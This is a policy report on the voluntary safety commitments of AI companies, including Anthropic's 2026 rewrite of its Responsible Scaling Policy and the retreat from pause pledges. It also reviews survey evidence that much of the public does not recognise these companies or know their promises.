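# Public Understanding of AI Policy and of AI Companies' Safety Commitments

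## What AI companies have promised, and what knowing it would mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies have made many public promises about safety, including promises to test new models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, publish the test results, refuse certain uses and, in the strongest cases, stop building a model that they cannot make safe. Each is a *safety commitment*, a public promise by an AI company about how it will test, secure, limit, disclose or withhold its systems. Most are also *voluntary commitments*, meaning that no law required them when the company made them.

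Governments have relied heavily on such promises. The Biden administration collected a set in 2023, the British and South Korean governments another in 2024, and the Trump administration a third in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the 2026 agreement created no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called the agreement morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

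An AI company that breaks a safety promise faces consequences only if somebody notices. People disagree about whether the general public needs to notice or a few specialists are enough, and the disagreement depends partly on how much ordinary citizens know. Most surveys of this knowledge are American. Judging whether their respondents know a lot or a little requires some idea of what there is to know, which is a good deal.

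### The kinds of promise

The first were the White House commitments, eight promises that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed in July 2023. Eight more firms signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) went through the text clause by clause in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* In one fairly concrete clause, the companies promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to run a copy of the model, with cybersecurity, safeguards against insiders and restricted access. Other clauses are much looser. In the seventh commitment the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to say what would count as breaking that. Wang and colleagues had to turn the eight commitments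 into 30 yes-or-no items before they could score compliance.

Only the sixth of the eight commitments, on reporting what models can and cannot do, obliges the companies to tell the public anything, so a citizen who knew the other seven would still have no way to check whether the companies kept them. The scope of the commitments also changed between the first two rounds of signing. In July they covered only models more powerful than any the industry had released, so a company well behind the leaders would have had very little to do. The September version covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best.

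The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 go further. Sixteen organisations signed at first, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records that others had joined by February 2025. "Frontier" here means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before a summit in France in early 2025, setting out the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, contains the strongest sentence in any of these agreements, in which the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if nothing can keep the risk below the threshold.

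The commitments leave the companies some discretion. They choose their own thresholds, with input from governments and other "trusted actors". They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details out of proportion to the benefit to society. Their approaches "may evolve in the future", as long as the companies publicly explain any changes.

The newest agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. The grand name means only AI, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for the technology, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, point out. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. They agreed that companies should have four layers of control over frontier models:

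- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it hacks into systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of them and sees that the company fixes what they find.

None of the four layers obliges a company to hold a model back, and in this respect the Accord is weaker than the Seoul text. Several of the practices were already in place at the six companies, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). Even the people in the room disagreed about what the Accord amounted to. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a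 start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The four-point plan is also called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", the name Duball used in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Someone who had read about it under that name might well tell a pollster that they had not heard of the Accord.

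Companies also make promises of their own in *frontier safety policies*, published documents that say which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation group METR compared three early policies and found that all three developers promised to secure the weights of models with more worrying abilities, put safeguards on their use, and halt development and deployment if those protections fell short. For example, Anthropic promises to maintain a named set of protections once a model can significantly help a person with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. These include classifiers, which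 are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them.

Some promises limit what customers may do with a company's models. Anthropic refuses to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or to run weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Its refusal to lift these two limits for the US military led to a public clash with the Pentagon in early 2026. Promises of this kind fall outside Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company wrote for catastrophic risks. It deals with other concerns in a separate Usage Policy. A citizen who wanted to know everything Anthropic has promised would therefore need at least these two documents and the agreements it signed with governments.

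### Who holds what

The table shows which leading developers had signed each government-brokered agreement as of December 2026, and where each stood on the most demanding promise, to hold back a model it cannot make safe. The data on signatures come from Wang and colleagues, AGORA and Mascellino. The information on the retreats at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta comes from Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, which describes a report by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety.

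| Company | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 | Promise to hold back an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Seoul clause; reviewers for the Institute say it weakened or dropped its own earlier pledge |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed | Seoul clause; since February 2026 its own policy makes delay depend on what rivals do |
| Google DeepMind (Google signs) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Seoul clause; same verdict from the reviewers as for OpenAI |
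| Meta | Signed | Signed | Signed | Seoul clause; same verdict from the reviewers as for OpenAI |
| xAI | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | Seoul clause |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Seoul clause |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Seoul clause |
| Zhipu AI (China) | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign | Seoul clause |

The middle columns differ little from company to company. All eight developers signed the Seoul text, and four of them signed everything. The companies differ mostly in the last column, which covers documents that each company writes for itself and can rewrite when it likes.

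### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's change of policy is the best-documented case. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to have a stricter set of safeguards ready if a model passed a certain level of dangerous capability. The company called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was for the models of the day and ASL-3 for more capable ones. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more.

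The numbers had force because falling behind carried a penalty. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, said more plainly that if Anthropic came to believe its tools' abilities had outrun its power to control them, "they would stop building them."

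On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company describes its old position as a commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The new policy has two lists instead of a single standard. The first sets out what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. The second sets out more demanding measures that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should take, but the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

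The two lists barely differ on the basic chemical and biological weapons threshold, where Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard continuously. They differ more for the most capable models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that no user, not even a team backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing it. For itself, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its critical development work, systematic checks on the model's behaviour, better attacks on its own safeguards, and published reports on all of this. It adds that it cannot, acting alone, guarantee the safety of AI that advanced. These are serious commitments, but they are to make an effort, whereas Anthropic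 previously promised an outcome.

Two new publications now serve much of the purpose that the pause promise used to serve. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a list of dated public goals. Anthropic says it will grade itself on them but expressly does not call them hard commitments. The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain what the company's models can do, what protections are in place, and why it thinks the benefit is worth the remaining risk. Outside experts must review a report only if it covers models at the two-years-in-one level and omits too much for an outside researcher to judge it properly. Anthropic's own officers, board or trustees decide whether it omits that much, although many employees see the full version and can object.

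In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model at the two-years-in-one level and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. This leaves a large gap, because neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind. Outsiders would probably most want a company to stop in that situation, but Anthropic thinks that stopping alone would then do harm. The company also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

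Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. The first is that the capability levels turned out to be blurry, so a model could come near a threshold without anyone being able to show that it had crossed it. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company cannot confidently claim that the risk is low, but those tests do not prove that the risk is high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models arrive before such studies finish. The second reason is that federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, with little progress on safety. The third is that some protections at the higher levels may be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

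All three rest on an argument about collective action. If one careful developer pauses while the others carry on, the least careful set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this had not yet happened when it wrote the policy. It also considered defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

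I cannot be a matter of simple bad faith, then, but it is still a retreat.

 

It is a retreat because the promise mattered most at the higher levels, and Anthropic withdrew it before reaching them. However, the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and earlier versions had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Readers who took the 2023 document as an unconditional promise had missed that language.

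It is unclear whether the rewrite also breaks the Seoul promise, in which Anthropic and other companies committed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below their thresholds. The same text lets signatories change their approach if they publish their reasons, which Anthropic did. A critic could reply that companies may change their approach but must still achieve the same result. No one is responsible for deciding which reading is correct.

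### A moving target

The policy has kept changing since. The version history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, lists five entries between February and July 2026, most of which Anthropic explains in a running log. In April it clarified what it meant by doubling the rate of AI progress, and stated more plainly that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Later that month it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In May it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

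Small edits can change what a commitment requires. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and in the same update it lengthened the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered threats from sophisticated insiders in general. Until then, the explicit exception had been for highly sophisticated insiders working under state pressure. Anthropic logged both changes openly, but anyone who checked its conduct against the previous year's rule would have reached the wrong conclusion.

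A promise can also disappear because the company has kept it. Anthropic's Roadmap included a goal to build an in-house method of attacking the company's own safeguards that would do at least as well as the outsiders in its reward programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, and took it off the list on 19 October. A casual visitor could not tell a goal the company had met from one it had quietly abandoned, because neither is on the current page.

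Axios reports that the Future of Life Institute's seven outside reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached specified danger thresholds. The panel called this "moving the goalposts". The reviewers are not neutral, since the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and several of them share its worries. Their finding also groups weakened commitments with eliminated ones, though these changes may differ a good deal. Anthropic's own documents support the finding about Anthropic. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, also told Axios that companies which once broadly prohibited military work now seek it.

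On 30 November 2026, Anthropic moved in the other direction and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Unlike the pause in the 2023 policy, this one does not cover development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible. He presents the company's recent actions as voluntary first steps that it hopes to formalise over time. Two days after the announcement, Anthropic still listed the July text as the current version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

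### Five levels of knowledge

"Knowing about AI companies' promises" can therefore mean very different things. This report separates five levels of knowledge, each harder to reach than the one before. Anthropic's promise to pause can illustrate all five.

*Name recognition* is the lowest level of knowledge. A person at this level sees the name "Anthropic" and says they have heard of it, but may think the company makes medicines.

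*Event awareness* means having heard of a particular dispute, release or change of policy. For example, a person has it if they remember a news item from February 2026 about an AI company loosening its safety rules, even if they don't remember which company it was or what the rules were.

*Attribution* means matching a commitment to the company that made it. For example, a person picks Anthropic from a list when asked which developer published a Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 with a promise to pause. Attribution is tricky to test because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also made pause promises, and every company in the table signed the Seoul clause. A question about who "promised to stop if AI became too dangerous" therefore has at least eight defensible answers, so a fair question has to use wording that only one company used.

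*Knowledge of content* means knowing what the company undertook to do, and under what conditions. Myers West's one-sentence version conveys most of this for the 2023 promise, but no such sentence is enough for the 2026 policy. A person would have to know that Anthropic now promises delay only when it is clearly ahead or when all its relevant rivals have the risk under control, and that the Roadmap goals do not bind it.

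*Tracking* means keeping attribution up to date as companies keep, change or drop their commitments. For the pause promise, this means following the original from 2023, its removal in February 2026, the April clarification and the halt to general releases in November. A citizen who learned about the promise in 2023 and then stopped paying attention would probably conclude from the November news that Anthropic was doing what it had always said it would do. They would have the company and the word "pause" right, but would not know that Anthropic had withdrawn the promise nine months earlier.

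## What surveys show the public knows

Of the five levels of knowledge, pollsters have measured name recognition well and event awareness a little. None of the surveys reviewed here tested the other three, which are whether people can match a commitment to the company that made it, explain what it required, and say whether it is still in effect. Estimates of how much the public knows about AI companies' commitments therefore have to rely on answers to easier questions, mostly from Americans.

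### Hearing about AI

Nearly every American adult has heard of AI. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 48% of 5,119 adults said in February 2026 that they had heard or read a lot about it, and another 48% said a little. The share saying "a lot" was 26% in 2022 and had reached 47% by 2025. Pew changed the question slightly in 2026, so the one-point rise since then means very little. Awareness of chatbots grew faster, with the share of adults who had heard at least a little about them rising from 72% in August 2024 to 87% in February 2026.

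The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked a similar question twice, of about 1,300 adults each time, with five possible answers from "a great deal" to "nothing at all". In the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 45% chose one of the top two answers in February and March, and 43% did so in June and July. Both figures are close to Pew's 48%, and the drop between them is well within the margin of error. Annenberg's own summary figures for high awareness are higher, at 78% in the spring and 76% in the summer, because they include the third of respondents who chose "a moderate amount".

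Most of Annenberg's respondents took part both times, so we can see how steady their answers are. The correlation between their spring and summer answers was 0.56, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else. Some people will have read a good deal about AI in between. But nobody can have heard less by the summer than they had by the spring, so much of the movement probably comes from people choosing differently among vague labels. People who have heard the same amount may choose different labels, and the same person may switch from "a lot" to "moderate amount" four months later.

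These questions also require very little knowledge. A person can have heard a lot about AI in the sense they measure without knowing that any company has promised anything. When Pew asked people which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, chatbots were the most common answer at 29%, but 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including "The Terminator".

People still give opinions on AI policy. In Annenberg's summer survey, only 1% were unsure whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In the spring, a third had been unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. People can answer the first question from a general feeling about AI and government, but the second is easier to answer with some idea of what each level of government can do.

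### Company names

The best evidence on whether people recognise company names comes from a YouGov survey of 2,187 registered voters, conducted between 13 and 20 March 2026. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, by Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), reports the results. Respondents saw a list of ten real companies and an invented one, Moros, and ticked those they had heard of.

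At least 92% of respondents had heard of each of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta. Recognition was much lower for the AI specialists: 74% for OpenAI, 54% for the chipmaker Nvidia, 47% for Anthropic, 42% for the Chinese developer DeepSeek and 15% for Elon Musk's xAI. Only 1.8% said they had heard of Moros.

Slightly more than half of the registered voters surveyed did not tick Anthropic's name, even though the conditions were fairly favourable. Respondents only had to recognise the name when they saw it, and registered voters probably follow the news more closely than other adults. The survey also took place within weeks of Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon, which had put the company in the headlines.

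Recognition also varied between groups. People with a postgraduate degree were 26 percentage points more likely to have heard of Anthropic than people with a high school education or less. Democrats were 20 points more likely to have heard of it than Republicans, and men about 12 points more likely than women. The same gaps were smaller for OpenAI, at 20 points by education, 10 by party and 8.5 by gender. Age mattered most for DeepSeek. Voters aged 18 to 30 were 29 points more likely to have heard of it than those aged 65 or older.

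The party gap for Anthropic was twice the gap for OpenAI. The dispute may explain why, since Democrats had more reason to notice a company that was defying a Republican administration. This is a guess, because Alvarez and colleagues did not ask where people had come across the names. If it is right, some of the people who recognised Anthropic in March knew it mainly as the company in that fight, which would be a first step toward knowing one of its promises.

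Many people know a product without knowing who makes it. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) showed 1,690 American adults a list of eight AI tools, three of them (ChatGPT, Claude and Grok) with the developer's name in brackets. 90% had heard of "ChatGPT (OpenAI)", 16 points more than had heard of OpenAI in the Caltech survey. The difference was much larger for Musk's company, with 51% having heard of "Grok (xAI / Elon Musk)" against 15% for xAI. Musk's name, which only Verasight's list included, may have helped. Anthropic's Claude also reached 51%, barely above the figure for Anthropic itself.

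People can also have heard of a company without having an opinion about it. The polling firm Morning Consult regularly asks Americans whether they trust particular brands "to do the right thing", and lets them answer "Don't know / No opinion". *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) reports that in March and April 2026, 44% gave that answer for OpenAI, 73% for Anthropic and 80% for xAI. Among people who do not use AI, the share was about 20 points higher for each brand.

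| Developer | Had heard of the company (Alvarez and colleagues, registered voters) | Had heard of its AI product (Verasight, all adults) | Had no opinion on trusting the brand (Laughlin, all adults) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 96% | Gemini, 83% | Gemini, 47% |
| Meta | at least 92% | Meta AI / Llama, 67% | Meta AI, 32% |
| Microsoft | at least 92% | Copilot, 66% | Copilot, 47% |
| OpenAI | 74% | ChatGPT, 90% | OpenAI, 44% |
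| Anthropic | 47% | Claude, 51% | Anthropic, 73% |
| DeepSeek | 42% | DeepSeek, 31% | DeepSeek, 68% |
| xAI | 15% | Grok, 51% | xAI, 80% |

The last column is an imperfect measure of ignorance. Someone may know Anthropic well and still have no view on whether it does the right thing. Others may have a view of a company that has little to do with AI. Meta AI is the only brand that most non-users of AI have an opinion about, which Laughlin attributes to the prominence of Facebook and Meta. If so, many people who say they distrust Meta AI are judging Facebook.

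The figures still give some idea of how much reputation there is to lose. In the spring of 2026, about 17% of American adults trusted Anthropic at least somewhat, and 9% trusted it not much or not at all. News of a broken promise could change those people's minds, but it would be close to a first impression for everyone else.

### The Pentagon dispute

The Pentagon dispute is the only event in this field for which there is a good figure on Americans' awareness. Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults on 25 February 2026 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports that only 12% had heard "a lot" about the dispute, and 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all".

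For comparison, Marquette University (2026) found in April that 76% of its respondents had read or heard a lot about the war with Iran, and only 3% had heard nothing. It would be hard for any AI story to get as much attention as a war, and the two pollsters asked different questions. But the comparison shows that most Americans will say they have heard a lot about a big enough event.

The share probably rose above 12% later, because Morning Consult ran its survey while the government was still issuing threats. The Pentagon did not formally act against the company until early March, and none of these surveys measures how many people had heard of the dispute by then.

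Far more people had an opinion on the dispute than had followed it. In the same Morning Consult survey, 47% said that penalising Anthropic was government overreach and 29% said that it was necessary for national security. If these figures cover the whole sample, as they appear to, 76% of adults took a side. At most 44% had heard more than "not much" about the dispute, so at least 32% of adults would have taken a side after hearing little or nothing.

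People can give an opinion on a dispute they have just learned about because the poll question supplies much of what they need to answer it. Their answers still have value, since someone who dislikes government pressure on private companies can apply that principle to a new case. In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), nearly half of 1,541 registered voters sided with Anthropic over Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in early March, but this doesn't show that half the electorate knew which two limits Anthropic had refused to lift. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) takes its headline from respondents' opinions and reports their low awareness further down.

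The share of people who say they are unsure is a poor measure of how many lack knowledge. In the ITIF survey, 30% were unsure about "supply chain risk designations", the measure the Pentagon was threatening to use against Anthropic. About 70% therefore had a view on an obscure power that few of them can have heard of before that month.

People are readier to admit ignorance when a question makes it easy. In June, Verasight asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe. The results showed that 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. When Verasight asked the same people who should generally have the final say in safety disputes between the government and AI companies, only 35% were unsure. Part of the difference may come from the wording, since "not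 familiar enough" is easier to admit than "not sure". The rest presumably comes from people who have a general view about who should be in charge but do not know the case.

### Other countries, and AI laws

ChatGPT is well known in other countries too, and its smaller rivals may be even more obscure there. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covers Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with about 2,000 respondents in each. In the summer of 2025, awareness of ChatGPT ranged from 68% in Argentina to 79% in Denmark, and 10% of respondents had heard of none of the 13 AI tools listed, down from 22% a year earlier. CEDMO's *ChatGPT is Widely Known Across Europe* reports that about 80% of people in nine European countries were familiar with ChatGPT by the end of 2025.

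Germany has the most useful figures on the smaller developers. *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026), from the German digital industry's trade association, Bitkom, reports a telephone survey that asked 579 AI users about a list of AI products. Only 5% did not know ChatGPT, but 72% did not know Claude, 72% did not know Grok, and 77% did not know Le Chat, made by the French company Mistral. People who do not use AI would presumably have recognised fewer names. So although Anthropic's promises cover its models in both countries, Claude is probably much less familiar in Germany than in the United States, where half of all adults say they have heard of it.

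Surveys outside the United States are more useful on public awareness of AI law. The largest is University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. It found that 83% of respondents were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their own country. Awareness ranged from 5% in the Czech Republic to 49% in China. Among advanced economies, it was 32% in Norway, 24% each in Estonia, Latvia, Singapore and Switzerland, and below 17% in all the others. In Australia, 10% were aware of any, according to KPMG (2025).

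This question has a right answer in some countries, unlike most survey questions about AI. The Czech Republic is in the European Union, whose AI Act had entered into force a few months before the survey, so at least 95% of Czech respondents were unaware of a major law that applied to them. Americans who said no were less clearly wrong, because the United States had no comparable federal statute, although some state laws and government policies would have counted.

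The higher figures in countries such as China, India and Nigeria need some caution. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that online surveys in emerging economies can over-represent younger, more urban and better educated people, and that this was a particular problem in Nigeria. The study reports that differences between countries remain after controlling for age and education.

In the same study, 43% of respondents thought that current laws and safeguards were adequate. If 17% were aware of any rules, then at least about a quarter of respondents approved of rules they had never heard of. This estimate is approximate because the 43% is an average over four related statements. These people may assume that somebody is already overseeing AI. This could matter a good deal for voluntary commitments, because people who believe that the law already covers AI have less reason to ask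 what the companies have promised.

People are more likely to say they have heard of an AI law when the survey names it. The polling firm Forsa asked 1,001 Germans, apparently in late 2024, whether they had ever heard of the "EU AI Act". The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act* reports that 72% had not, so up to 28% had. But in the Melbourne survey, at around the same time, fewer than 17% of Germans were aware of any AI law. Some people probably recognised a name they would not have recalled on their own, and others probably said yes because an EU law on AI sounded plausible.

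Awareness of laws outside AI can also be low. In the summer of 2025, Ipsos asked 25,024 people about the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms that most Europeans use and had applied in full for more than a year. Only 25% of men and 16% of women had heard of it, even though the question began by explaining what the law was, according to EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation. It would be surprising if more people had heard of a company's frontier safety policy.

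### How far to trust the answers

Almost all of these figures are self-reported. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on public attitudes to AI, found that few surveys test what people know. Most ask respondents to rate their own knowledge, and many assume that respondents are familiar with AI.

People tend to do worse when somebody tests them. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2018 survey by Zhang and Dafoe in which only 28% of American adults correctly said that Netflix or Amazon recommendations use AI, and 36% said the same of Facebook's photo tagging. In a British survey from 2019 or earlier, 42% could give a plausible definition of AI, and a quarter thought it simply meant robots. By August 2023, 66% of British adults claimed they could explain AI at least partly. The public had probably learned something by then, since ChatGPT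 had appeared between the two surveys. But nobody checked the explanations in the later survey, so we can't tell how much of the increase is knowledge rather than confidence.

A fictional item is an easy way to check such claims. Alvarez and colleagues made up Moros, so anyone who ticked it was careless, confused or trying to seem informed. If people tick real but unfamiliar names for the same reasons at about the same rate, roughly 1.8 points of every company's score are false. That would be a small part of OpenAI's 74%, but about an eighth of xAI's 15%.

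The Caltech figures also contain errors in the other direction. About 4% of voters did not tick Google or Amazon, and it is hard to believe that 4% of American voters have never heard of Amazon. Voters aged 18 to 30 were between 8 and 14 points less likely than those over 65 to say they had heard of the five giants, which include Apple and Google, and about 3 points more likely to say they had heard of Moros. Some of these young voters were probably clicking through the list without reading it properly, so the survey may also understate how many of them know the less famous companies.

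Including a fictional company such as Moros in a survey cannot catch every kind of mistake. Somebody may tick "Anthropic" because it sounds like "philanthropic", or because they have seen the name and think it belongs to a charity. Moros resembles few words that an ordinary American knows, so including it does not test for these mistakes. A short follow-up question about what each company does would have helped, but Alvarez and colleagues did not include one. The published results of the ITIF survey also do not mention a question about an invented dispute, which could have shown how many people claim to have heard of things that never happened.

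### The ceiling on attribution

The recognition figures limit how many people could match a promise to a company, because a person who has never heard of a company cannot know what it promised. In March 2026, then, at most 47% of American registered voters could have known that Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Policy, or that a few weeks earlier it had withdrawn its promise to pause.

The limit is tighter for comparing companies, because a voter has to have heard of both Anthropic and OpenAI to know that they made different promises. Since 74% knew OpenAI and 47% knew Anthropic, the share who knew both was between 21% (if the two groups overlapped as little as possible) and 47% (if everyone who knew Anthropic also knew OpenAI). The true share is probably near the top of that range, because people who know the more obscure company usually know the famous one. For a longer list, the share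 who know every company can't exceed the share who know the least familiar one. Unless xAI has become much better known since March, no more than about 15% of voters could name all six signatories of the White House Accord.

People may know a company by its product. A voter might remember that "the people who make Claude" refused to let the military use it for autonomous weapons, without recognising the word "Anthropic". Counting people who know the product raises the upper limit on the share of the public who could know about a company's commitments. Going by Verasight's figures, that limit would be 51% for Anthropic, 51% for xAI and 90% for OpenAI.

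Nine in ten adults have heard of ChatGPT, and based on these figures, anywhere from none to all of them could know what OpenAI has promised. For Anthropic, lack of awareness rules out about half the country from knowing its commitments. This is a problem for any theory of accountability that depends on the public, because Anthropic has published some of the most detailed commitments and its change of policy is the best documented.

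The true level of attribution is almost certainly well below these ceilings, because attribution is harder than recognition. Multiplying results from separate surveys does not give a reliable estimate of the share of Americans who are well informed. In the Caltech survey, 47% had heard of Anthropic. In Morning Consult's tracking, 27% had an opinion of it, and in the ITIF survey, 12% had heard a lot about its dispute with the Pentagon. The product of these three figures is 1.5%.

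Multiplying the three figures would make sense only if the groups were independent, so that people who had heard a lot about the dispute were no more likely than anyone else to know Anthropic's name. But nearly all of them must have known it. The share who met all three conditions could be as high as 12% if the figures described the same people at the same time, but they do not. The first comes from registered voters and the others from all adults. The ITIF survey took place before the dispute peaked, and the other two took place mostly or entirely afterwards. A person could also know what Anthropic had refused to do without having heard "a lot" about the dispute, or without having any view on the company's trustworthiness.

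DeepSeek is the only AI specialist whose company and product share a name, so Caltech and Verasight both asked about "DeepSeek". In March 42% had heard of it, but in June only 31% had. Sampling error cannot explain a gap that large. Registered voters may know more than other adults, or people may tick fewer boxes on a list of tools than on a list of companies. A ten-point difference between two pollsters may therefore not reflect a difference in what the public knows, and Claude's four-point lead over Anthropic should not carry much weight.

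Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, say that pollsters word their questions too differently for easy comparison and that the United States has no comprehensive, long-running survey of attitudes to AI. This is a particular problem for safety commitments because they change every few months. Without a comparable earlier survey, even a perfect survey of what people knew in March 2026 could not show whether they had noticed any change in February.

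A direct test would not be hard to design. A pollster could describe a commitment in words that only one company has used, and ask people to pick the company from a list that includes an invented one. A second question could describe a commitment that nobody has made. Both questions would need a "don't know" option, because lucky guesses can easily outnumber answers based on knowledge. Suppose that 10% of people know which of four companies made a promise and everyone else guesses at random. A quarter of the other 90% will guess correctly, so 32.5% of people will give the right answer. A newspaper could then report that a third of Americans know who promised what, even though more than two-thirds of the correct answers were guesses.

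To measure whether people keep track of changes in a company's policy, a pollster would have to survey the same people before and after a change. Annenberg already has a suitable panel. It kept 93% of its spring respondents for the summer survey, which asked them about data centres.

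## The view that promises hold only if the public watches

A company that breaks a contract or the law may face a lawsuit or a regulator, but one that breaks a voluntary commitment mostly risks other people's disapproval and whatever they do about it. Some people conclude that companies keep such commitments only if the public is watching. If they are right, it is bad news that about half of American voters do not recognise Anthropic's name.

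Few people hold this view without qualification, but groups that publish scorecards of AI companies rely on something close to it, and so do companies that expect safety to win them business.

### Scorecards and the "race to the top"

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024) quotes Max Tegmark as saying that the aim of grading AI companies was "to give the public a clear picture of where these AI labs stand". In Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025), he explains that even well-meaning companies have an incentive to release products before their competitors do instead of taking the time to make them safe. Public grades could give companies an incentive to take that time.

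In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C+ or a C, and the other five companies got a D or D-. Five of the eight answered the Institute's survey, which Cumming (2025) called "a win for transparency" in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Answering was voluntary, so these companies presumably cared at least a little about their grades. But the grades did not prevent the retreat from pause promises that the Institute's reviewers reported seven months later. Axios reports that the July edition combined 37 indicators, so a reader who sees only the overall grade cannot tell which promise a company has broken.

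Tegmark looks to law as well as public opinion. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), he argues that the race might not have escalated if companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. As it is, he says, all of the labs "succumb to the incentives".

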